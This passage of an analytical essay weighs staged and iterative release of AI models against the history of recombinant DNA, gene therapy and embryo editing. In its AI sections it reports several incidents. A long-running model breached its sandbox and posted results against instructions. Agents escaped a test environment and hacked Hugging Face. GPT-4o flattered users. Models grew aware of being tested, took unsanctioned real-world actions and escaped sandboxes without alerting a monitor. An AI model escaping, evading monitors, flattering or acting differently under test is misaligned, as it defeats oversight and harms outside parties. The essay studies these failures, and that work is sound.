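Conjecture's argument about compounding now deserves more weight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that productivity gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching the level at which AI research could accelerate itself. If so, growth may become faster than exponential, and advances made several years earlier would have lost us more time than Shah's objection allows for.

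Christiano's overhang argument is still persuasive for RLHF because the technique is cheap and fairly obvious. Developers who had neglected it could have added it to a finished model for a fraction of a percent of the training cost, so avoiding it would have caused little delay and left a large improvement that could be made quickly later. The argument is weaker for inputs that take longer to add, such as chip factories.

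## Releasing AI models in stages, from GPT-2 to 2026

The dispute over RLHF was about what safety researchers should build. Whether to release a weak model to the public is a separate decision, which OpenAI has faced with every language model since 2019. The records of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic together provide the longest test so far of the transfer, containment and pull-forward premises.

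### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any passage a user typed in. The company published a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, fearing that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases left time to weigh the risks and benefits at each size.

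Four outside groups did research during that time. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a particular subject. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the last model.

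People surveyed by Cornell gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The next version scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small difference between these two scores as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on.

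The worry about detection was justified, because a detector that is usually right can still make mostly false accusations when machine-written text is rare. If machines wrote 1% of a million articles, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written articles, but also 49,500 human-written ones. About five out of six accusations would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, about one in 11 would be false.

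By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where the company couldn't watch them, so it would have learned only of misuse that somebody noticed and reported.

OpenAI also couldn't take back any version it had published, so if it found a problem, it could only stop the next release. Staging made each irreversible step smaller, but this protection soon weakened as other developers built similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Within days of the August release, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

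### Iterative deployment

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 by keeping the weights private. From June 2020, developers could send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back, so the company could see how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. It had prepared for political disinformation, but found people producing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Research before release had led OpenAI to design its safeguards for the wrong kinds of misuse, which is good evidence that developers can learn things about misuse from releasing a model that they can't learn in a laboratory.

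A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it, as long as the weights haven't leaked. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week the weights were on public file-sharing networks. Once people have copies, they can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so a developer who later discovers a dangerous ability can only warn people about it.

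*How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains why OpenAI releases models early. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people can, to arrive in a single jump. If it did, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with more caution than they appear to need, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it argues that people can learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

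Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of that release (Fortune, 2025). He said OpenAI had deployed GPT-2 iteratively, releasing the model step by step and sharing lessons along the way. In his view, the company's retelling made caution look alarmist unless someone could prove that danger was imminent.

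OpenAI seems to have partly conceded the point. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier version of the text, in which OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2 and called its caution toward such systems "disproportionate". OpenAI now writes that it "initially didn't release" the model and that this kind of caution produced safety lessons. The nine months of partner research and published findings also fit Brundage's account better.

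A bigger problem with the argument from continuity is that a model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its ability rises smoothly. A model that gives up when its access is blocked may have similar test scores to a slightly more persistent one that looks for another way in, but developers learn little about how to contain the second by watching the first. OpenAI allows for this when it writes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that it may restrict future models to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools a model has made.

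### Bing and the flattering update

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Within ten days, users had published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them, and one in which it told a journalist it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five exchanges, and within days it began raising the limit.

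Microsoft could have learned this lesson without a wider preview. In November 2022, a user in an earlier, smaller trial complained on a Microsoft support forum about the chatbot's hostility. Microsoft either didn't notice the complaint or didn't act on it before the launch.

The fix worked for Bing, but developers did not retain the general lesson that long conversations reveal failures that short tests miss. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

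By then OpenAI had had a failure of its own. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it gave ChatGPT's users an updated version of the GPT-4o model that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' responses and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

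By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update flattered users. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so four days was long enough to expose many people to the problem. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because the users being flattered rated the update well.

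The episode supports the containment premise for hosted models, since OpenAI could undo the update for everybody. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August of that year, many users protested that they had lost a model they were attached to, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. A developer can technically withdraw a hosted model at any time, but doing so gets harder as more people rely on it.

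OpenAI applied the specific lesson about flattery. It promised to test for flattery before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to add a trial stage for volunteers. In its GPT-5 safety report, it reported that flattery had fallen to about a third of GPT-4o's rate in its own tests. OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to warnings that its measurements did not confirm, but this promise was harder to keep.

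### Failures before any release

In 2026 the most serious incidents came from models that the public could not yet use. OpenAI had let some employees use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and reported back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on a public website, though its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

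OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the response. The company suspended access, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews each task as a whole, since individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. It then restored limited access.

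OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it does support small, closely watched trials. Tests written for models that give up did not show how a model that keeps trying would behave. The case gives much less support to public release, because a few employees found the failures. Even this leak could not be fully undone. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people in the same programming contest had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

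In a much worse incident in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the agents had turned internal software into a message board, and later used a previously unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet. OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have prompted it to act sooner. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both the misbehaviour and how far the company's safeguards had covered internal evaluations.

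OpenAI had already built its monitor for employees who used the long-running model by the time of the breach, but what it had learned there did not protect it during testing. As with GPT-4o, people had signs of trouble before the damage and responded too late. OpenAI's response was stronger this time. It stopped some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the halt applied to reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to deploy, and that the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer while the company carried out smaller-scale evaluations.

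Both incidents complicate the choice between releasing a model and withholding it, because an agent with tools can do harm outside the company while its makers are still testing it. The assumption that an unreleased model is contained therefore has to hold from the first training run in which the model can act, well before anyone decides whether to release it.

### Did ChatGPT bring stronger AI closer?

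OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In December Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and on 6 February Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

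Anthropic's behaviour is more telling because it had deliberately waited. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used the model for safety research instead of selling it, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Another company's release had removed this reason for waiting by March 2023, when Anthropic released Claude and explained that the gap between Claude and what the public already had was now smaller.

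ChatGPT clearly sped up work on AI products, but it is harder to tell whether it sped up work on the strongest systems. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so the next big step in ability was not a result of ChatGPT's success. The largest training runs have also kept growing roughly fourfold a year, as they did before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had greatly sped up development, that growth might have noticeably accelerated.

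But ChatGPT may have had a large effect even though the trend stayed steady, because the trend might otherwise have slowed. Each fourfold step costs far more than the last, and investors might have stopped paying without a popular product. NVIDIA's sales of data-centre chips rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next.

Christiano estimated that $10 billion of extra investment brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. If ChatGPT caused the entire $32.5 billion rise in NVIDIA's sales, and the effect grows in proportion, ChatGPT would have brought powerful AI about three to 13 weeks closer. The true figure could be lower, since some of the growth would have happened anyway, or higher, since the spending continued in later years and drew more people into the field.

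Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters about the risk that the launch would accelerate AI development. According to the safety report published with the model, they expected that waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly would reduce this acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the six months. It added that quiet publicity may achieve little when a new ability is easy for anyone to try, which was true of ChatGPT.

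These weeks or months must be weighed against the benefits of alerting people to advanced AI. Governments paid little attention to it before ChatGPT, but within a year of ChatGPT's release Britain had founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff test models before release. Governments might have created such bodies after a less prominent release too, but probably later, with stronger models already in use. If ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by a month and government testing forward by a year, releasing it was worthwhile on this premise. If it also started a race in which no company dares to stop, the harm is much greater than the loss of a month, and nobody has a good way to measure the harm from the race.

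### Models that know about tests

Early deployment and pre-release tests are both supposed to teach people how AI systems behave. Their value depends on the model later behaving as it did under observation. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test.

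By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In the worst case, though, the model behaves differently whenever it considers that it might be in a test. Then only the 40 runs in which it never considered this are informative, and 40 runs without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 7%. The real loss of information is probably smaller, because a model may consider the possibility without believing it, and may act as usual even if it does believe it.

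Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The tests would overstate the model's safety if awareness made it more careful, and understate it if awareness made it more reckless.

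In 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally available models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves the connection on by default.

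The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. So believing that it is only in a test can make a model behave worse, and a model can mistakenly believe this while acting in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought it was being tested.

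As a result, good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it used to be, though bad behaviour is still a useful warning. The problem is probably growing, since models do not always say when they are aware of being tested, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Monitoring deployed models should help because it provides evidence about real use, but monitors can miss harmful behavior. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, it succeeded 45% of the time without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The researchers had told the models to try to escape, and they tested a version without its usual safeguards. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs, so if it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of runs there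 ended in an undetected escape. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The same AISI study found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Much of what laboratories learned from reading earlier models' reasoning may not carry over to models that need to write down less of it, even though the change came from ordinary improvement and not a sudden jump.

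### What laboratories held back, and why

By 2025 companies were again keeping some models from the public, for several different reasons.

| Model | What the company did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model, July 2025 | Kept it in-house for months | It was experimental research |
| OpenAI's model with downloadable weights, July 2025 | Delayed its release to August | More safety tests, since nobody can pull weights back |
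| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Withheld it from general release | Its ability in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Suspended limited internal use | Unwanted actions that tests had missed |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Delayed its release | Review of safety practices after the Hugging Face breach |

The mathematics model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI cited no danger. The model with downloadable weights was weaker than OpenAI's best, but OpenAI took an extra precaution before releasing it, fine-tuning it for biology and hacking to see how dangerous an ill-intentioned user could make it. A developer that can't withdraw a model later has to do this kind of work in advance.

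Mythos Preview is the closest parallel to GPT-2, because Anthropic held it back over what people might do with it, though this time the model had already shown the ability that caused concern. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but also much more capable and therefore better at getting round restrictions. A better-behaved model can still be riskier. If it misbehaves half as often as an earlier model but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought that misuse by people was probably the main near-term danger and was glad that Anthropic had limited access.

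Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws can give defenders time to fix them. How much time they get depends on how soon another developer builds an equally capable model, which took about six months for GPT-2. If the second model's weights can be downloaded, defenders' only chance to prepare is while the first model is restricted.

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 mentions a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that was meant for internal use only. Anthropic expected it to be noticeably more useful than its predecessors for the company's own work. This arrangement is awkward for the overhang argument because the pull-forward effect remains, since the model can help build its successors, but the public gets no practice with it and outsiders learn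 about its failures only if the company tells them.

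## Genetic engineering: the 1974 moratorium, gene therapy and embryo editing

In 1974, 45 years before OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, molecular biologists held back a technique for making recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. Enzymes cut the DNA and leave ends that stick together, so a scientist can splice a piece from one species into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The scientist then puts the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the plasmid and its foreign DNA as it multiplies. Laboratories had already done this with DNA from a frog and a fruit fly.

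In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link plasmids to DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so an engineered strain might spread its new DNA widely. The signatories acknowledged that the risk was only potential, since hardly any data existed. Other recombinant DNA experiments could continue, although AI Impacts describes the moratorium as a ban on all of them.

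According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium, although many protested. Time's *Doomsday* found no similar self-policing by scientists since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

### The graded restart after Asilomar

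The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 an international group of scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records that the scientists agreed most work should resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Standards would be strict at first and change as people learned more.

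| Estimated risk | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
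| High | Making an organism that could seriously harm staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air |
| Too high for now | Using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None judged adequate |

At the meeting, scientists also realised that they could make the weak version safer by breeding bacteria and plasmids that barely survive outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected this to cut the danger by many orders of magnitude.

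In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines combined four levels of laboratory security with three levels of biological containment, which were based on how poorly the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and again in 1980. By the early 1980s most experiments required little more than good laboratory practice.

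Direct tests had helped to justify this. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain, after decades of growing in dishes, colonised the human gut poorly.

The first products took years to arrive. The company Genentech got bacteria to make a human hormone, somatostatin, in 1977 and human insulin in 1978. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the insulin in October 1982, eight years after the letter. Human growth hormone followed in 1985 and a hepatitis B vaccine in 1986.

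This progress was rapid, but it's hard to call it a burst caused by the pause. The technique was only about a year old when the moratorium began, so there was no earlier trend to catch up with. Seven months also left little time for inputs to build up, and the restrictions that followed were loosened in steps. Those restrictions did affect who got ahead. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules were more lenient on synthetic DNA than on natural human DNA. A rival team from Harvard had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England, where it accidentally cloned the rat insulin gene.

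Most of the work probably carried little risk from the start, which may be why no known disaster followed. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes *E. coli* as perhaps the best-understood species in the world at the time, and researchers had handled it for decades without exceptional precautions. The pause can't have prevented much, because few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. The strict rules can't explain why the technique stayed safe after NIH relaxed them and far more laboratories took it up.

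That explanation fits the average experiment better than the most dangerous ones. Work with toxin genes and dangerous germs still needs special containment, so the good record doesn't show that the experiments of greatest concern were harmless. In 1974, nobody had the evidence that later justified relaxing the rules. If the risk had turned out to be large, the graded restart would have exposed people to the safest experiments first and left time to stop. It delayed some laboratories by a few years, but scientists gained disabled bacteria and data on the hazard.

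### What the first gene therapies revealed

Gene therapy applies the same splicing technique to patients. Doctors usually deliver a working gene with a vector, a virus with some of its own genes removed. The first vectors delivered genes inefficiently, and researchers knew little about their effects in people.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a disease in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. In September 1999 he became the 18th patient in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He received a high dose of an adenovirus (a relative of common cold viruses) that carried the missing gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

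The fault was real, but researchers could have found it without a death. Serious liver reactions in earlier patients were a warning, but the trial continued, and the FDA concluded that the researchers had failed to report those reactions promptly. It also concluded that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for the trial. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar vector at higher doses.

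The leukaemias that followed gene therapy for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency were harder to foresee. Boys with this disease are born with almost no working immune defences. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London took stem cells from the bone marrow of 20 boys, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells. Most of the boys gained a working immune system, but five later developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

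A retrovirus inserts its DNA into the patient's chromosomes, and this one carried sequences that strongly activate nearby genes. In some cells, the DNA had inserted beside a gene that can cause cancer. Researchers knew this could happen but had thought it very unlikely, and animal experiments had given them little reason to think otherwise.

With a one-in-four risk of leukaemia, treating ten patients gave a 94% chance of at least one case. The delay mattered more than the number of patients, because the leukaemias took roughly two and a half to six years to appear. If a similar vector had been given to 1,000 patients a year, about 2,500 people would have received it before the first case appeared, and more than 600 of them would have developed leukaemia. Doctors learned about the fault with limited harm because the disease they were treating was very rare.

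The deaths and cancers also set the field back. The FDA suspended the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials in 2000, and in 2003 it halted 27 trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. Investors left the field. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003 and Europe approved one for a rare metabolic disease in 2012, but the FDA did not approve one for an inherited disease until December 2017.

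Researchers used the time to fix the vectors. Many moved from adenovirus to adeno-associated virus (AAV), which provokes a weaker immune response. Others removed the retrovirus's powerful switches. A later trial used a retrovirus altered in this way to treat nine boys with the same immune deficiency, and none had developed leukaemia after one to three years. That was weak evidence, since at the old risk there was about an 8% chance of no cases among nine boys, and cases might have appeared later.

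Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome, another immune deficiency, gives a clearer comparison. Seven of the ten children in an early German trial developed leukaemia. In December 2025, the FDA approved a treatment that uses a redesigned vector and had caused no leukaemia in its trials. This is good evidence for the transfer premise, because what doctors learned from the old vector protected patients who received the new one.

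The protection was incomplete, though. Skysona, which the FDA approved in 2022 for a fatal brain disease, also uses a newer type of vector, but with a strong genetic switch taken from a mouse virus. By 2025, ten of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers. The problem that killed Gelsinger has also returned. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy who died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the vector. In 2025, two teenagers with the same disease died of liver failure after taking Elevidys, an approved AAV therapy, and the FDA later restricted it to patients who could still walk. AAV is gentler than adenovirus at the same dose, but reaching muscles throughout the body takes a very large dose.

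Doctors are still discovering harms that appear years after gene therapy. In January 2026 the FDA halted two AAV trials after doctors found a brain tumour in a child who had received one of the therapies about four years earlier. An initial analysis found vector DNA inserted into the tumour's genome, a problem researchers had associated mainly with retroviruses.

Gene therapy has also had successes. In 2023 Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, became the first FDA-approved therapy to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby a treatment made only for him, which corrected a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. His disease, like Gelsinger's, prevented the liver from clearing ammonia. Fat particles, rather than a virus, carried the treatment, so it avoided the reaction that had killed Gelsinger. But a patient in a trial of another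 CRISPR treatment delivered in fat particles died that November after severe liver injury.

Early use therefore exposed faults that laboratory work had missed, and those faults affected only the patients who had agreed to the risk. Patients are unlikely to pass an unintended edit in their blood or liver cells to their children.

### Editing that children inherit

Heritable editing changes sperm, eggs or embryos that clinics then use to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that a third baby had been born. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* reports that He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan. Wits University's *South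 Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is still no proof that the edits protect against HIV.

Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer quoted by Scientific American, says some people take the births as evidence that embryo editing is safe, because nobody has reported problems in the twins. Three healthy children would be almost no evidence of safety. Even if 63% of edited children came to harm, there would be a 5% chance that all three would be unharmed. The children are also too young to show any harm that appears in adulthood.

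Better tools have appeared since 2018. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and embryos often repair the cut badly. Base editing changes one letter of the DNA without cutting both strands. In a study published in September 2026, a team led by the biologist Dieter Egli used base editing on single-cell embryos. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that in some experiments every cell carried the edit and the embryo seemed to develop normally. In others, the editor changed different cells in different ways or deleted large pieces of chromosome, though such deletions were much rarer than with CRISPR. Egli concluded that nobody can yet use the method safely in a clinic.

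Mosaic embryos, whose cells differ genetically, are hard to detect. A clinic can remove only a few cells without destroying the embryo. Suppose an embryo has 100 cells, ten of which carry a harmful error. A random sample of five would miss all ten about 58% of the time. In an example from Wits University, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might fail if the unedited cells went on to form the liver.

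### Moratoriums and companies

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. According to Undark, they estimate that research into the risks would take "much more than a decade". If they are right, the moratorium would expire before the research was finished, and scientists would have better tools without the evidence to use them safely.

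Each year the US Congress adds a passage of about 100 words to the federal budget that prevents the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress could end this ban by leaving the passage out. The ban was still in force when Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, described a company that hopes to change opinion. British law also forbids clinical use of edited embryos, according to the University of Cambridge.

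South Africa's position is less settled. Its research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patients' advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 did not decide whether to allow the practice. Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting it. Also in October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

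Several companies have set out to edit embryos. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR in August 2025 that her new company, later called Manhattan Genomics, would do the work openly and with good intentions. That company and another, Bootstrap Bio, had both shut down by April 2026 because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces. Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. Another company, Preventive, says it aims to find out whether editing can safely prevent severe disease. Undark cites a Wall Street Journal report that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

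### How an overhang could form

A ban on embryo editing could create an overhang. It stops clinics from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but the tools and knowledge they would need keep improving. Drug companies pay for better editing tools to treat patients who are already alive. Geneticists link more genes to diseases and traits. Fertility clinics get better at testing embryos, and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, according to Undark. If the ban ended suddenly, clinics could combine all of this at once, without ever having followed a small group of edited children.

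The build-up premise is more secure here than for AI, because little of the investment depends on editing embryos. The inputs are also starting to be combined. According to Zimmer (2026), Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos for thousands of disorders, will support the next stage of Egli's research, which will include editing embryos at about 100 cells, when clinics usually test them.

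It is much less clear how fast clinics could move after a ban. OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) gives estimates ranging from a year or two to several decades for when embryo editing might be ready. At a 2025 meeting of enthusiasts in California, the biologist Max Berry said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Any rush would probably be small, since each birth still needs IVF and a pregnancy. It could also happen during a ban, in a country that doesn't enforce one.

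Someone who wanted to prevent an overhang might suggest starting with a weak version of embryo editing that corrects a single gene for couples who have no other way to have a healthy child of their own. Few couples would need it, because most couples at risk can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, about three in four of their embryos will not develop the disease. Editing offers something new only where every embryo would inherit the disorder. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, summarised by Undark, estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States.

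Twelve births a year are too few to learn from quickly. By the rule of three, doctors need about 300 births to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one child in 100. That would take 25 years, plus the time the harm takes to appear. Other countries have more such couples, perhaps 200 in India for one blood disorder and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease, but many of them would have little access to IVF.

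Correcting one gene would also teach doctors only part of what they would need to know about the strong version, which would alter many genes to raise intelligence or change other traits. It would show how often editing causes deletions and mosaic embryos. But doctors already know what the intended change does, because a correction restores a version of the gene that millions of healthy people have. Nobody has such evidence for a new combination of dozens of variants. Intelligence depends on many genes and the environment, and the experts Undark consulted doubt that editing genes to raise it would work.

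Editing embryos to prevent disease could still bring enhancement closer. Berry told the same meeting that heritable editing was "only for enhancement", because so few couples need it to avoid disease. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, wants to start with couples who have no alternative and might then extend editing to patients who produce few embryos. She does not endorse enhancement but can imagine others arguing for it once editing is safe. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society, expects some parents to edit reluctantly because other parents' choices or discrimination make them feel obliged to.

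### Errors that appear decades later

Gene therapy showed that the longer a treatment's harm takes to appear, the more people it can affect. In embryo editing, the delay could be 40 years instead of four. If 1,000 edited children were born each year and an error caused disease at age 40, about 40,000 people would have been edited before the first cases appeared, and the oldest would already have had children. Clinics could then stop editing embryos, but that would not remove the error from anyone who had inherited it.

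However, an inherited error does not necessarily spread through the population. If it is in one of a person's two copies of a gene, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A person with two children passes it to one of them on average, so the number of carriers stays roughly constant unless the error affects survival or fertility. Carriers who know about it could also use IVF and choose embryos without it.

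In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging molecular techniques could make edits reversible, which would weaken the traditional case against heritable editing. Reversal would help most with the intended edit, since doctors know where it is. An unnoticed, unintended deletion would be much harder to undo. Even after doctors found it, reversing it in an adult's sperm or egg cells might protect future children without curing the adult.

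Researchers can learn some of what they need without starting any pregnancies. Egli's team reported no large deletions in early results posted in June 2026, but did report some in the version published in September, after more laboratory work had revealed the danger without putting a child at risk. This kind of research can continue under a ban on edited pregnancies, so safety knowledge would build up along with the tools. It can't reveal diseases of middle age, because Egli's team followed the embryos for only six or seven days. As Saha says, establishing real safety would require following children over the long term, and delaying the first births would not shorten that follow-up.

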